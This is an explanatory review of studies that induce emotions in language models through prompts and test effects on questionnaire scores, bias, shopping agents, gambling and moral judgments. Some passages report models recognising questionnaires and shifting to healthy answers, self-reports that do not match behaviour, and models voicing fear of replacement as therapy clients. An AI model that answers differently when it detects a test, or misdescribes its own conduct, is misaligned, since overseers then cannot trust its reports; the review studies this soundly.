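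### What a high score could mean

Language models are trained on text that includes psychology textbooks, questionnaires and many first-person accounts of trauma. From these, a model could predict that someone who has just been through an ambush will describe themselves as tense, and as calmer after a breathing exercise. That prediction would be enough to produce the scores that Ben-Zion and colleagues found, even if the ambush story changed nothing else in the model.

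To test this explanation, Schulz and Scheuber showed the texts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from different developers than GPT-4, and asked each model to forecast the questionnaire score of a person who had read them. The forecasts matched the direction and approximate size of the published rise and fall, but not the score for each individual text. All three models responded that they did not know the study, which makes recall unlikely but does not rule out traces of the study in their training text.

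The forecasts show that the experiment could not determine whether GPT-4 had an internal state resembling anxiety, because the model would have given the same answers with or without one. In the new runs, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation exercises than any forecast had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a reason to examine the model's internals, but not as evidence of such a state.

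They also audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text had run a test that could rule out prediction from the training text as an explanation. Two language models coded the studies, and no human coders checked their work. But this finding depends less on judgment than most, since it only requires looking for a forecast or a similar test.

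More specifically, the model may be answering as the narrator. The trauma accounts and the questionnaire items are both in the first person. After 300 words from someone caught in an ambush, "I am tense" could easily be that person's next sentence, and "very much so" would be the right answer for them. The instruction to describe a "current state" does not specify whose state to describe. The exercise written for chatbots may have succeeded because it shifted the "I" of the text from the survivor back to a chatbot, or just because it was the most soothing of the five.

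The STICSA results also fit the explanation that the model is answering for the speaker in the passage. Coda-Forno and colleagues used the trait version of the questionnaire, which asks how people feel in general. Reading 100 words about somebody's fears should not greatly change how often a person says they agonise over their problems, but a higher score makes sense if the model is answering as someone who has just listed their fears.

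One way to test this would be to tell the same story in the third person. If the score depended on the narrator's voice, it should rise much less. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that who describes the emotion could matter, but they tested only the first person. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a broader reason for caution. It draws on the view that a language model always plays some character, and the same model can play one that claims to be conscious and another that denies it.

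Finally, the score might be the model's report of a change inside it. Some evidence suggests that such reports are unreliable. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added internal patterns associated with pain, sadness and fear to open models while they worked. When asked, the models almost never named the added state, although a simple classifier could identify it from their activations. If models can fail to report such a pattern, a low anxiety score is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

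### Chatbots as therapy clients

Unlike the researchers in the trauma experiments, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues gave the models no distressing content in *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025, revised July 2026). They told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that each model was a therapy client and the researcher its therapist, asked open questions about its past, relationships and fears, and then gave it a long series of clinical questionnaires. The models described their training as a difficult childhood and safety testing as a betrayal. Claude repeatedly declined the client role and answered that it had no feelings to report.

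The researchers gave each questionnaire both one item per message and all at once. The format made a large difference for ChatGPT. In its most extensive reasoning mode, it scored 12 out of 21 on the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, when the items came one by one, and 0 when they came together. Its score on a worry questionnaire fell from 80, the highest possible, to 16, the lowest. Grok's scores were also often lower when the items came together, but Gemini's GAD-7 scores were higher, at 19 instead of 15 for the Pro version and 16 instead of 7 for the Fast version.

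Khadangi and colleagues attribute the drop in ChatGPT's and Grok's scores to the models recognising the test. When these models saw a complete questionnaire, they often identified it and gave answers close to the healthy end of the scale. The studies by Ben-Zion and colleagues and by Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the items one at a time, which makes a questionnaire harder to recognise. This was a sensible way to avoid item-order effects, but it may also partly explain why their scores could rise so high.

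Recognition cannot explain everything, as a later experiment by Khadangi's group shows. They ran 100 sessions, 25 with each of four interview styles, and gave the GAD-7 one item at a time at the end of every session. Then they asked the model whether it knew the questionnaire, and it named the GAD-7 correctly every time. Yet the scores differed widely:

| Interview style | Mean GAD-7 score (0 to 21) |
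|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 |
| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer in new terms | 14.0 |
| Neutral interview | 0.04 |
| Polite refusal to discuss feelings | 0.00 |

In people, 10 to 14 points count as moderate anxiety. The score in the last row excludes one session in which the model declined to answer. The models may not have identified the questionnaire until the researchers asked about it, but the differences between the styles would still need explaining.

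These scores are hard to reconcile with the relaxation results if both questionnaires measure the same underlying state. Calming text lowered GPT-4's anxiety score, while a warm therapist raised the scores of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini from almost nothing to the moderate range. A simpler explanation is that the models give answers that fit the kind of conversation they are in. Someone who has just done a relaxation exercise is expected to feel calm, and a client talking to a sympathetic therapist is expected to have troubles.

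The interviews provide no evidence beyond the model's answers, so they can't show whether the warm interview revealed an anxiety that the neutral one left hidden. People also admit more to a therapist they trust, but a clinician could check them for other signs of anxiety, such as poor sleep or avoidance.

Khadangi and colleagues do not think that playing a client explains all of their results. The same themes, including punishment in training and the fear of being replaced, appeared in the first answers of new conversations and persisted after the researchers contradicted them. They conclude that each model has a stable tendency to describe itself in terms of the conflict between being useful and being constrained. They may be right about the themes, but the anxiety scores were not stable, since high scores could appear or disappear depending on the interview style.

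Claude's refusal adds to the doubt, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did answer the STAI-s in Schulz and Scheuber's replication and scored higher after the trauma accounts. The same family of models can therefore decline to describe any feelings or answer as an anxious person would, depending on how the researchers set up the conversation.

### Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

If an anxiety score reflects a general change in a model, it should help predict what the model does in other tasks. Researchers have tested this mainly with questionnaires about personality, attitudes and habits. The results give some idea of how far to trust models' self-reports.

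Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, suspected that questionnaires written for people cover the wrong topics for models. He wrote 300 items about chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The answers formed five traits, and the items within each trait agreed closely. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09.

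Only wordiness showed a noticeable correlation (0.40), and with 25 models even that could be chance. For caution, the trait the raters scored most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. Contreras concludes that a questionnaire can pass every test of consistency and still reveal almost nothing about behaviour. The same applies to the checks that six models passed on the STICSA. Reordering and rewording the items showed that the answers were stable, which a useful measure requires, but stability does not establish what the answers measure.

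Earlier and parallel studies also found that models' self-reports are a poor guide to their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found weak or absent links between self-reported agreeableness and the tendency to flatter, and between self-reported self-control and risk-taking. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested whether, within each model, stronger agreement with one statement than another matched the model's behaviour. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits stronger agreement generally went with less of the corresponding behaviour.

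Questions about a specific task can predict a model's behaviour better than questions about broad personality traits. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on risk-taking, honesty, yielding to other people's opinions and implicit bias. Some questionnaire items asked about personality traits, and others asked what the model intended to do in the task, such as whether it would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the task-specific items predicted behaviour in the first three tasks about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40. The personality items predicted almost nothing. On the bias task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

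Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The link between the model's answers and its behaviour remained for honesty and implicit bias, but largely disappeared for yielding to others. In that task, the model's stated intention had apparently affected its behaviour only because the statement was still in the conversation.

If researchers induce anxiety, give the questionnaire and then set another task in the same conversation, the model's anxious answers become part of the emotional text. Any change in its responses to the task could come from those answers instead of the original story. Giving the questionnaire and the task separately, each after the same passage, is safer. Coda-Forno and colleagues did this when they added a test of social bias.

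None of these studies of self-report induced an emotion. They compared relatively lasting differences between models, or between settings of one model, whereas an induction changes a model's score from one prompt to the next. Even if a model describes its general habits inaccurately, its anxiety score might still track short-term changes in its behaviour. Researchers have to measure that behaviour directly to find out.

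## Effects of induced anxiety on social bias, choices and accuracy

Coda-Forno and colleagues measured behaviour directly with their test of social bias. Other groups have since studied models' shopping choices, gambling and exam answers after emotional text, with conflicting results.

### Ambiguous questions about people

Coda-Forno and colleagues took their ambiguous questions from an existing benchmark. In one item, a narrator sees a grandson and his grandfather outside a Walmart, trying to book an Uber. Who was not comfortable using the phone? The model can name the grandfather or the grandson, which counts as biased, or answer that nobody can tell. (The paper's appendix prints a longer variant, which adds that the grandson was struggling with the app. That sentence answers the question, so variants like it can't measure bias in the same way.)

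The researchers wrote 40 anxiety preprompts of graded strength and measured how much each one raised a model's score on the STICSA questionnaire. This let them check whether the texts that raised the score most also produced the most biased answers. To save money, they used only 30 questions from each of five categories of bias, such as age and race. The smaller sample probably made little difference, because the benchmark is very repetitive, with 16 variants of the Uber scene alone.

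They analysed the answers with a mixed-effects regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a biased answer while letting groups of answers, such as those from one model, have different baselines. If the probability of a biased answer is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and a coefficient of b multiplies the odds by e^b. The last column below applies each coefficient to a hypothetical model that gives biased answers 20% of the time.

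| Change | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Biased answers, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious text instead of no text | 0.62 | 1.86 | 32% |
| Neutral text instead of no text | 0.71 | 2.03 | 34% |
| One more unit of questionnaire score | 0.08 | 1.08 | 21% |

Passages about chocolate chip cookies and other plain facts therefore raised bias at least as much as passages about feeling anxious. Anxious text nearly doubled the odds of a biased answer compared with no text, but the comparison with neutral text gives no evidence that anxiety caused the increase. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that asking the models to state a known fact, as the neutral prompt did, may have prepared them for a test of knowledge. A model that has just stated a fact might well be more likely to name someone than to answer that nobody can tell.

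The only remaining evidence that anxiety has an effect is the graded relation in the last row. If one unit means one point on the questionnaire's four-point answer scale, this relation is weak, because going from the lowest possible score to the highest would multiply the odds by only 1.27.

This relation also held among the neutral texts alone. One interpretation is that even faint traces of anxiety in a text raise both the anxiety score and the number of biased answers. Another is that some texts, for whatever reason, weaken the influence of the chatbots' training. Developers train chatbots both to describe themselves as calm and to avoid guessing about people from stereotypes, so weakening that influence would also raise both measures. This second explanation fits the results for GPT-3 and Falcon, which lacked training from human feedback, started with high anxiety scores and gave by far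 the most biased answers.

### Models that may have seen the answers

The graded relation appeared in four of the six models, but not in GPT-4 or Claude 1. Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect that both had seen the benchmark during training. They cite OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4, but have no such evidence for Claude 1 and accept that it may simply have been less biased. A model that has learned that "nobody can tell" is the expected answer may keep giving it after an anxious passage and might still fail on new questions. The GPT-4 result therefore doesn't show that the model was immune to anxious text. But two of six models is a substantial share, and the researchers proposed contamination only after seeing the exceptions.

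Falcon, by contrast, gave biased answers to 95% of the questions with no preprompt, so doubling its odds of a biased answer would raise that figure only to about 97%.

The researchers also checked whether anxious text merely made the models answer at random. Of the answers that changed after an anxious passage, at least 80% became biased in every model except Claude 1. The researchers compared this with the 66.7% expected from random answers, since two of the three options name a person. That baseline is too low for a model that usually answers correctly. If its first answer was the correct one, "nobody can tell", any change must end in a name, so even random changes would all count as biased.

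All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the bias test on current ones. Newer models may do much better on such questions, or may have learned this benchmark in training, so a repeat would need newly written questions.

### Two versions of the same paper

The study's claims became more modest between its two versions. The April 2023 version was titled *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*. The 2024 revision removed exploration from the title and weakened the claim about bias from "increases" to "can induce".

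The first version tested one model, GPT-3.5, with three anxious, three happy and three neutral preprompts. It reported a strong increase in bias after anxious text, but this was relative to happy text. The same gap would appear if happy text reduced bias and anxious text had no effect. The first version also found that GPT-3.5 scored higher for anxiety than people, averaging 2.20 points per item against 1.98 for 300 volunteers. The revised version tested six models and found scores broadly similar to those of people.

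In the first version, GPT-3.5 also played a game with two slot machines whose average payouts it did not know. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the model played 200 games after each preprompt. A player in such a game has to choose between exploiting the machine that looks better so far and exploring the other one. The researchers modelled the probability of choosing the first machine as

Φ(w₁V + w₂V/TU + w₃RU).

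V is the estimated difference in payout between the machines, TU is the total uncertainty about both, and RU is how much more uncertain the first machine's payout is than the second's. Φ converts the sum into a probability. A high w₁ means the player follows the estimated payouts (exploitation). The w₂ term makes choices more random as total uncertainty grows (random exploration), and a high w₃ means the player prefers the machine it knows less about (directed exploration).

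Compared with anxious texts, happy ones raised w₁ by 0.69 and lowered w₂ by 0.99 and w₃ by 0.11. The claim that anxiety increases exploration is based on this comparison, so again the happy text may have caused the difference. The model's winnings suggest this too. It won 0.49 more per round after happy text than after anxious text, and 0.45 more than after neutral text, so its winnings after anxious and neutral text were nearly the same.

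### Groceries after a trauma story

Ziv Ben-Zion, who led the trauma experiment on GPT-4, later tested with three colleagues whether the same kind of text changes what a model buys. They published the study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026, and SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026) describes its design and results. The researchers set up ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as agents that chose actions instead of only writing replies. Each had to fill a basket from a simulated Walmart catalogue with a budget of $27, $54 or $108.

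Before shopping, the agent read one of five accounts of trauma, on the same themes as the questionnaire study. The researchers ran every combination of model, budget and account 50 times, for 2,250 runs in total. They added 450 runs with neutral texts, including one about a two-chamber legislature and one about a calm morning walk. They then scored how healthy each basket was, from 0 to 1, using a measure based on British and European food rating systems. They did not tell the agents about this score.

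According to SmarterArticles, the trauma accounts lowered the average score by 0.105, while neutral texts changed it by about 0.007. The account of an ambush had the largest effect (0.126) and the account of an attack by another person the smallest (0.081). The effect size d ranged from 1.07 to 2.05 across the conditions, and was 1.34 for ChatGPT-5, 1.56 for Gemini and 2.02 for Claude.

This is better evidence than the bias test that emotional content has an effect, because the neutral texts here had almost no effect. One of them, the calm walk, also matches a trauma story more closely than the legislature text does.

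However, the values of d make the effect look larger than it is, because they imply a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.08 among one model's baskets, so SmarterArticles' comparison with typical effects in experimental psychology is unfair. The drop itself, about a tenth of the scale, is easier to interpret and still large enough to matter to someone whose agent shops every week.

Ben-Zion and his colleagues describe the change as "directionally consistent with stress-linked decision biases documented in humans", such as the tendency to choose comfort food under stress, but they do not claim that the agents felt anything. A model could have learned this pattern from text about stressed people and reproduced it, much as it may answer a questionnaire in the voice of a trauma narrator. The agents might also have been choosing food on the narrator's behalf.

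Some of the stories could give an agent a reason to buy different food. After a natural disaster, it makes sense to buy tins, biscuits and other food that keeps without a fridge, and many of these items would score badly for health. Researchers could test this by describing the same flood to the agent in the style of a dry insurance report. If the baskets became just as unhealthy, the facts would be enough to explain the effect. All five emotional stories were also about danger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distress from that of excitement. Adding a joyful but equally dramatic story, such as a narrow victory in a championship, would help separate the two.

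### Gambling after an angry scene

Ho and colleagues found much smaller effects in the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player starts with a loan of 2,000 points and draws repeatedly from four decks of cards. Two decks pay 100 points per draw but carry penalties large enough to cause a net loss in the long run. The other two pay only 50 points per draw but yield a net gain. Players must learn this from their wins and losses. The usual score is the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones. The researchers modelled their design on a human experiment by De Vries and colleagues (2008), in which people in a happy mood learned faster in the early rounds than people in a sad one.

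The experiment tested four small open models (GPT-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B), each under three agent designs. The "Query" agent received a list of its past results before each draw, the "ReAct" agent wrote out its reasoning before drawing, and the "Reflexion" agent kept a short note of lessons and revised it as it went.

The researchers concentrated on anger because it was the emotion their scenes conveyed most strongly and consistently. For each of the 12 combinations of model and agent, they compared angry and ordinary runs on four measures: the score in rounds 1 to 20, in rounds 21 to 40 and over all 40 rounds, and the profit. Only two of these 48 tests were significant. If anger had no effect, a 5% threshold would produce about 2.4 significant results on average. Both came from the ReAct agent with Qwen3-4B, which chose worse in the first 20 rounds and made less profit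 in the angry runs.

Ho and colleagues conclude that anger has no stable average effect, but with only 18 runs per condition they could have missed a modest one. Moving one draw from a bad deck to a good one changes the score by 2 points. For the Reflexion agents, the smallest difference they could reliably detect in a block of 20 rounds was between 6 and 8 points, so anger would have had to change three or four of the 20 draws to be reliably detected. The other two designs were more sensitive, with detection limits between about 1 and 5 points.

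Profit was lower after the angry scene in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the average drop across all 12 was about 6% of the starting sum. The 12 results are not independent, because the researchers used the same sequences of wins and losses throughout. They are therefore only weak evidence, but they fit a small harmful effect at least as well as no effect.

The researchers found no general pattern, so they looked for effects of anger in particular situations. With GPT-oss-20b as a Reflexion agent, ordinary runs that began badly usually recovered in rounds 21 to 40, while angry runs that began badly recovered less. In two other models the difference was weak or absent. Anger also changed how the agents explored. Qwen2.5-7B as a Query agent settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier when angry (d = −1.29), but GPT-oss-20b with the same design settled later (d = 0.85). These changes did not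 reliably lead to worse choices afterwards.

These findings are hard to trust. There were many combinations and measures to search through, so some were likely to show a large difference by chance. An effect that reverses between two models could be real, since models differ, but it needs to be confirmed with new runs. The ordinary runs also had no scene in place of the angry one, so even the clear difference for Qwen2.5-7B could come from the presence of any story, angry or not.

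Three people identified the intended emotion in an average of 95% of the study's emotional scenes, and language models did about as well. This confirms that the scenes conveyed anger, sadness, anxiety or happiness, but not that they put the playing model into a corresponding state, because the models that rated the scenes were instructed to judge the emotion in the text and not their own.

### Emotional phrases and test scores

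Interest in emotional prompts began with the hope that they would make models more accurate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, added eleven short phrases to questions, one at a time. The best known is "This is very important to my career". They called the method EmotionPrompt and tested it on 45 tasks with six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They reported improvements of 8% on 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 115% on 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench.

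Both headline figures depend on choosing the best phrase after seeing the results. The paper averages scores over the six models, separately for prompts written by people and prompts generated by a program. On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means human expert performance.

| Tasks and prompts | No phrase | Average of 11 phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human prompts | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
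| Instruction Induction, generated prompts | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
| The same with worked examples, human prompts | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| The same with worked examples, generated prompts | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |
| BIG-Bench, human prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, generated prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The average percentage gain from "no phrase" to "best phrase" is 8.0% over the first four rows and 115% over the last two, which exactly matches the headline figures. For an average phrase, the gains are 2.2% and 61%. Most of that 61% comes from the last row, where the models started barely above chance, so a rise of less than 3 points on a 100-point scale is a 118% gain. With prompts written by people, an average phrase improved the BIG-Bench score by half a point.

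Choosing the best of many options after seeing their scores produces an apparent gain even when none of them has an effect. Suppose that eleven phrases have no effect, and that chance moves each score by about 2 points in either direction. The best of the eleven will then come out about 3 points ahead on average, which is close to the gap between the average phrase and the best phrase in the first row.

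It is also doubtful that the phrases worked through emotion. Some encouraged the model to be sure of its answer or to take another look, which is useful advice in any tone. "This is very important to my career" adds information about how much depends on the answer. An unemotional instruction to check the answer would have been a good control. The paper did test one unemotional sentence, "Let's think step by step", which changed the scores far more than the emotional phrases did. It lowered the average in the first row from 51.65 to 46.74 and GPT-4's score from 80.75 to 59.72.

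In a follow-up, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added "EmotionAttack", emotional texts meant to worsen models' performance. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* tested the original method and several other popular techniques on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and found no consistent improvements.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, ran a broader test in which the user expressed the emotion. They had GPT-4o write sentences of five to eight words expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, and put one before each question. One angry sentence, for instance, expressed disbelief that anyone was "even discussing this nonsense". The questions came from six benchmarks covering school mathematics, mixed reasoning problems, medicine, reading comprehension, everyday knowledge and social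 situations. The main models tested were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Most of the changes in accuracy were small. On the mathematics problems, the three main models each scored about 94% or 95% without an emotional sentence, and adding one changed their scores by no more than half a percentage point. The largest drop for a fourth model, GPT-oss, was 1.8 points, when the sentence expressed anger. Moving the sentence to the middle or the end made little difference. Rewording the problem itself could reduce accuracy much more than adding an emotional sentence. When the researchers did both, accuracy fell in every case, by nearly 8 points at worst.

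In the medical questions, Zhao and colleagues compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and varied the intensity of the other emotions in the same way. More intense wording lowered accuracy slightly in some cases but not in others. Sentences written by four graduate students gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o.

The exception was SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. The emotional sentences changed accuracy more on its questions, but an emotion that helped one model could hurt another, and no emotion was best overall. The researchers suggest that emotional context interferes most when the task already involves feelings and intentions. One possible reason is that the model treats the user's outburst as part of the story. If a question asks how Anna will feel after a party, the model might take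 "I feel like crying over this mess" as Anna's own comment, a mistake it would not make with an arithmetic problem.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose one of the six emotions for each question. On five of the benchmarks, the program did at least as well as the average result from using a single emotion throughout, and often better. They take this as evidence that the variation contains a usable signal. The gain is more credible than EmotionPrompt's because they trained the program on one set of questions and tested it on another. Yet it may have little to do with emotion, since six neutral sentences would also change some answers, and a program might learn to choose among those just as well. The study included no neutral sentences. This hardly matters where the effects are near zero, but it leaves the cause of the larger changes on social questions unclear.

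### Why the results disagree

The studies use tasks that differ in how strongly they determine the answer. A sum has one solution, and modern models usually find it. *Sticks and Stones* (2026) reports that five leading models of 2026 got 88.9% of the answers right on four reasoning benchmarks with neutral wording, so emotional phrases have limited room to improve accuracy. A shopping list has no correct answer, so even a slight preference for comfort food can affect many of the items an agent chooses. The larger changes on social questions fit this pattern. The bias results fit it too, because the older models had not firmly learned to answer that there was no way to tell.

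The gambling game does not fit as easily, because the players had plenty of freedom to choose badly. But they also had a stated goal and saw the result of every draw, so an agent that kept losing points had a reason to change decks, whatever scene it had imagined beforehand. The shopping agents received no similar feedback when their baskets became less healthy. If feedback explains the difference, the effect of an angry scene should be largest at the start of a game and then fade. Ho and colleagues' data are too noisy to test this. In the first 20 rounds, anger lowered the score in 10 of the 12 combinations, but usually by less than the value of one draw.

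The emotional texts also differed greatly. Zhao and colleagues used a single short sentence, while the shopping agents read an account of a traumatic event, and adding "extremely" to the sentence does not make the two comparable. The source of the emotion differed too. A user's complaint before a question about a medical case is only a remark, whereas a first-person story can lead the model to continue as its narrator. Taking on that role could change a shopping list without affecting the model's knowledge of medicine.

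The shopping study also used large commercial models, while the gambling study used small open ones, so their disagreement could come from the models as easily as from the tasks. Noise played a part too. The same model fills its shopping baskets so similarly each time that 50 runs can reveal even a small shift. In the gambling study, a few early losses can change the rest of a card game, so a small effect is very hard to detect in 18 runs.

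Nobody has yet varied the freedom of the task separately from the length and force of the text. A direct test would give the same models the same trauma accounts and calm stories before a shopping trip, a card game and a set of medical questions. If only the shopping choices changed, the likely explanation would be the freedom of the task. If the medical answers also got worse, the likely explanation would be the length and force of the text, and the reassuring results with one-sentence prompts would not apply to users who tell a chatbot their whole story before asking for advice.

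## Emotional passages unrelated to the moral question

The studies of shopping, gambling and exam questions suggest that emotional text matters less when a task has one clearly correct answer. Shaw and colleagues came close to testing this for moral questions by putting the same emotional passages before both clear-cut cases and real dilemmas. Their design closely follows the human experiments on disgust.

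Shaw and colleagues expected pleasant passages to make models follow moral rules more often, and unpleasant ones less often. They drew these predictions mostly from another branch of psychology. In some experiments, people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Philosophers known as situationists use such results to argue that character explains less of our behaviour than we think.

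### The passages

The researchers took their texts from a psychological database of short first-person stories, which volunteers had rated for pleasantness from 1 to 9. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse somebody from their usual duties, as well as stories with a moral lesson or a change of mood. From the rest they chose ten unpleasant stories (rated below 4), ten neutral ones (4 to 6) and ten pleasant ones (above 6), and rewrote them in the second person. In a pleasant one, you wake by a lake on a camping trip. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk at a railway station grabs your sleeve, and he smells so bad that you try to hold your breath.

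The volunteers' ratings support the sorting by emotion, but the researchers relied on their own judgment that the stories are morally irrelevant. One supposedly neutral story, which Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) print in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, starts with birdsong and ends with you leaving a cafeteria "full of anger". The story about the drunk has a different problem, because he behaves badly as well as smelling bad. Landy and Goodwin raised the same objection to many disgust experiments. His story is also more arousing than one about a hairbrush, and the researchers sorted the stories only by pleasantness. Each group has ten stories, so a few odd ones can affect the average.

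Shaw and colleagues tested three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B) and one large commercial model, GPT-4.1.

### Choosing between following and breaking a rule

The first task uses cases from MoralChoice, the dataset in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues. Each case offers two actions, and annotators marked whether each action breaks any of ten common rules, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break your promises". The dataset has 687 clear-cut cases and 680 dilemmas. In one clear-cut case, you are a programmer who has found a dangerous security flaw, and you can either report it or use it to cause accidents. The model reads the emotional passage, then the word "Later", then the case, and must answer A or B.

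The researchers' name for their rule-following measure, p(follows) / (p(follows) + p(breaks)), is the marginal moral action probability. It ignores any probability that the model gives to other output. Here is an invented example for the programmer, with the probabilities of reporting and exploiting the flaw:

| Invented example | Reporting is option A | Reporting is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
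| No passage | 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.80 and 0.15 | 0.85 and 0.10 |
| Unpleasant passage | 0.86 and 0.09 | 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.68 and 0.27 |

Without a passage, the measure is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.10), or 89.5%. After the passage, it is 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.27), or 71.6%, almost 18 percentage points lower, but reporting the flaw is still the more likely answer in both orders.

These are the real averages, in per cent:

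| Model and cases | No passage | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant | Unpleasant minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, clear-cut | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama, clear-cut | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 | −9.2 |
| Qwen, clear-cut | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 | −12.7 |
| GPT-4.1, clear-cut | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 | −0.9 |
| Gemma, dilemmas | 63.8 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 62.9 | −2.4 |
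| Llama, dilemmas | 56.1 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 51.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen, dilemmas | 63.9 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 61.4 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4.1, dilemmas | 70.9 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 70.0 | −1.7 |

As predicted, all four models followed the rules less after unpleasant passages than after neutral ones. The difference was statistically significant for every model in both kinds of case.

The prediction about pleasant passages mostly failed. Compared with neutral passages, pleasant ones significantly raised the measure only in Qwen, and they significantly lowered it, by one point, in Llama's clear-cut cases. The other three models already scored between 97.9% and 99.6% on clear-cut cases after neutral passages, so their scores had little room to rise. Scores on the dilemmas had plenty of room to rise, but again only Qwen's rose by more than a point.

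Llama and Qwen changed more in the clear-cut cases than in the dilemmas. This also appears to contradict the idea that emotional text has more effect when the answer is open, but the measure works badly for dilemmas. Suppose a relative asks for help to die. Helping breaks the rule against killing, and refusing may break the rule against depriving people of their freedom. The case can then count under both rules, with refusing as the moral action under the first and helping under the second. If a passage makes the model more likely to refuse, the first score rises and the second falls. In a perfectly balanced set of dilemmas, these changes would nearly cancel out in the average, however the model behaved. Shaw and colleagues suspect that the consistent shifts in dilemmas come from imbalances in the dataset.

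### Confusion or immorality

A lower score can also mean that the model is choosing options by their letter. A model that always answers "A" scores exactly 50%, because the moral action is option A in one order and option B in the other. So anything that makes a model's answers depend less on the case moves its score towards 50% and makes the model look less moral.

Added text could easily do this. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues found that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. The letter A is also a common English word, and it appears in the story about the drunk. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) points to another cause: more text can make a model worse at a task even when it finds everything it needs.

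Llama's results look like this kind of confusion. Even neutral passages lowered its score in clear-cut cases by 20 points, and every kind of passage moved its score in dilemmas closer to 50%. Qwen's reaction to unpleasant passages also fits this explanation. If they made Qwen choose by letter in about a quarter of all cases, its scores would fall from the neutral level to roughly 86% in clear-cut cases and 62.5% in dilemmas. The measured scores were 86.1% and 61.4%. Separate results for the two orders would show whether this happened, but the published averages combine them.

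### Judging what other people do

The second task doesn't have this weakness. It uses Norm Bank, a collection of short descriptions of everyday behaviour. For each one, the model has to answer "It's good", "It's acceptable" or "It's wrong". The task is also closer to the disgust experiments, because the model judges somebody else's act rather than choosing its own. The table gives the average probability of "It's wrong", in per cent.

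| Model | No passage | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 33.4 | 35.8 | 35.0 | 50.2 |
| Llama | 78.3 | 75.1 | 79.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen | 11.9 | 16.3 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 32.8 |

The three small models condemned more after unpleasant passages than after neutral ones, Gemma and Qwen by about 15 points. Random answering can't explain this, because it would push all three answers towards a third each, whereas Qwen's probability of "It's good" fell slightly from the 9% it had after neutral passages. The extra condemnation came mainly from "It's acceptable", so these models were changing their judgments from permissible to wrong. Tak and colleagues also got harsher moral ratings from a Qwen3 model after inducing disgust.

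GPT-4.1 is the exception. It was most likely to answer "It's wrong" after neutral passages, and significantly less likely to do so after unpleasant ones. Neutral passages raised the likelihood of that answer by more than 6 points compared with no passage, and unpleasant ones raised it by nearly 4.

The third task uses 250 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The model can blame the poster, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. Shaw and colleagues put the emotional passage at the start of the system prompt, which led to odd instructions. In one, a description of a morning of skiing is followed by "Later, you are a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas."

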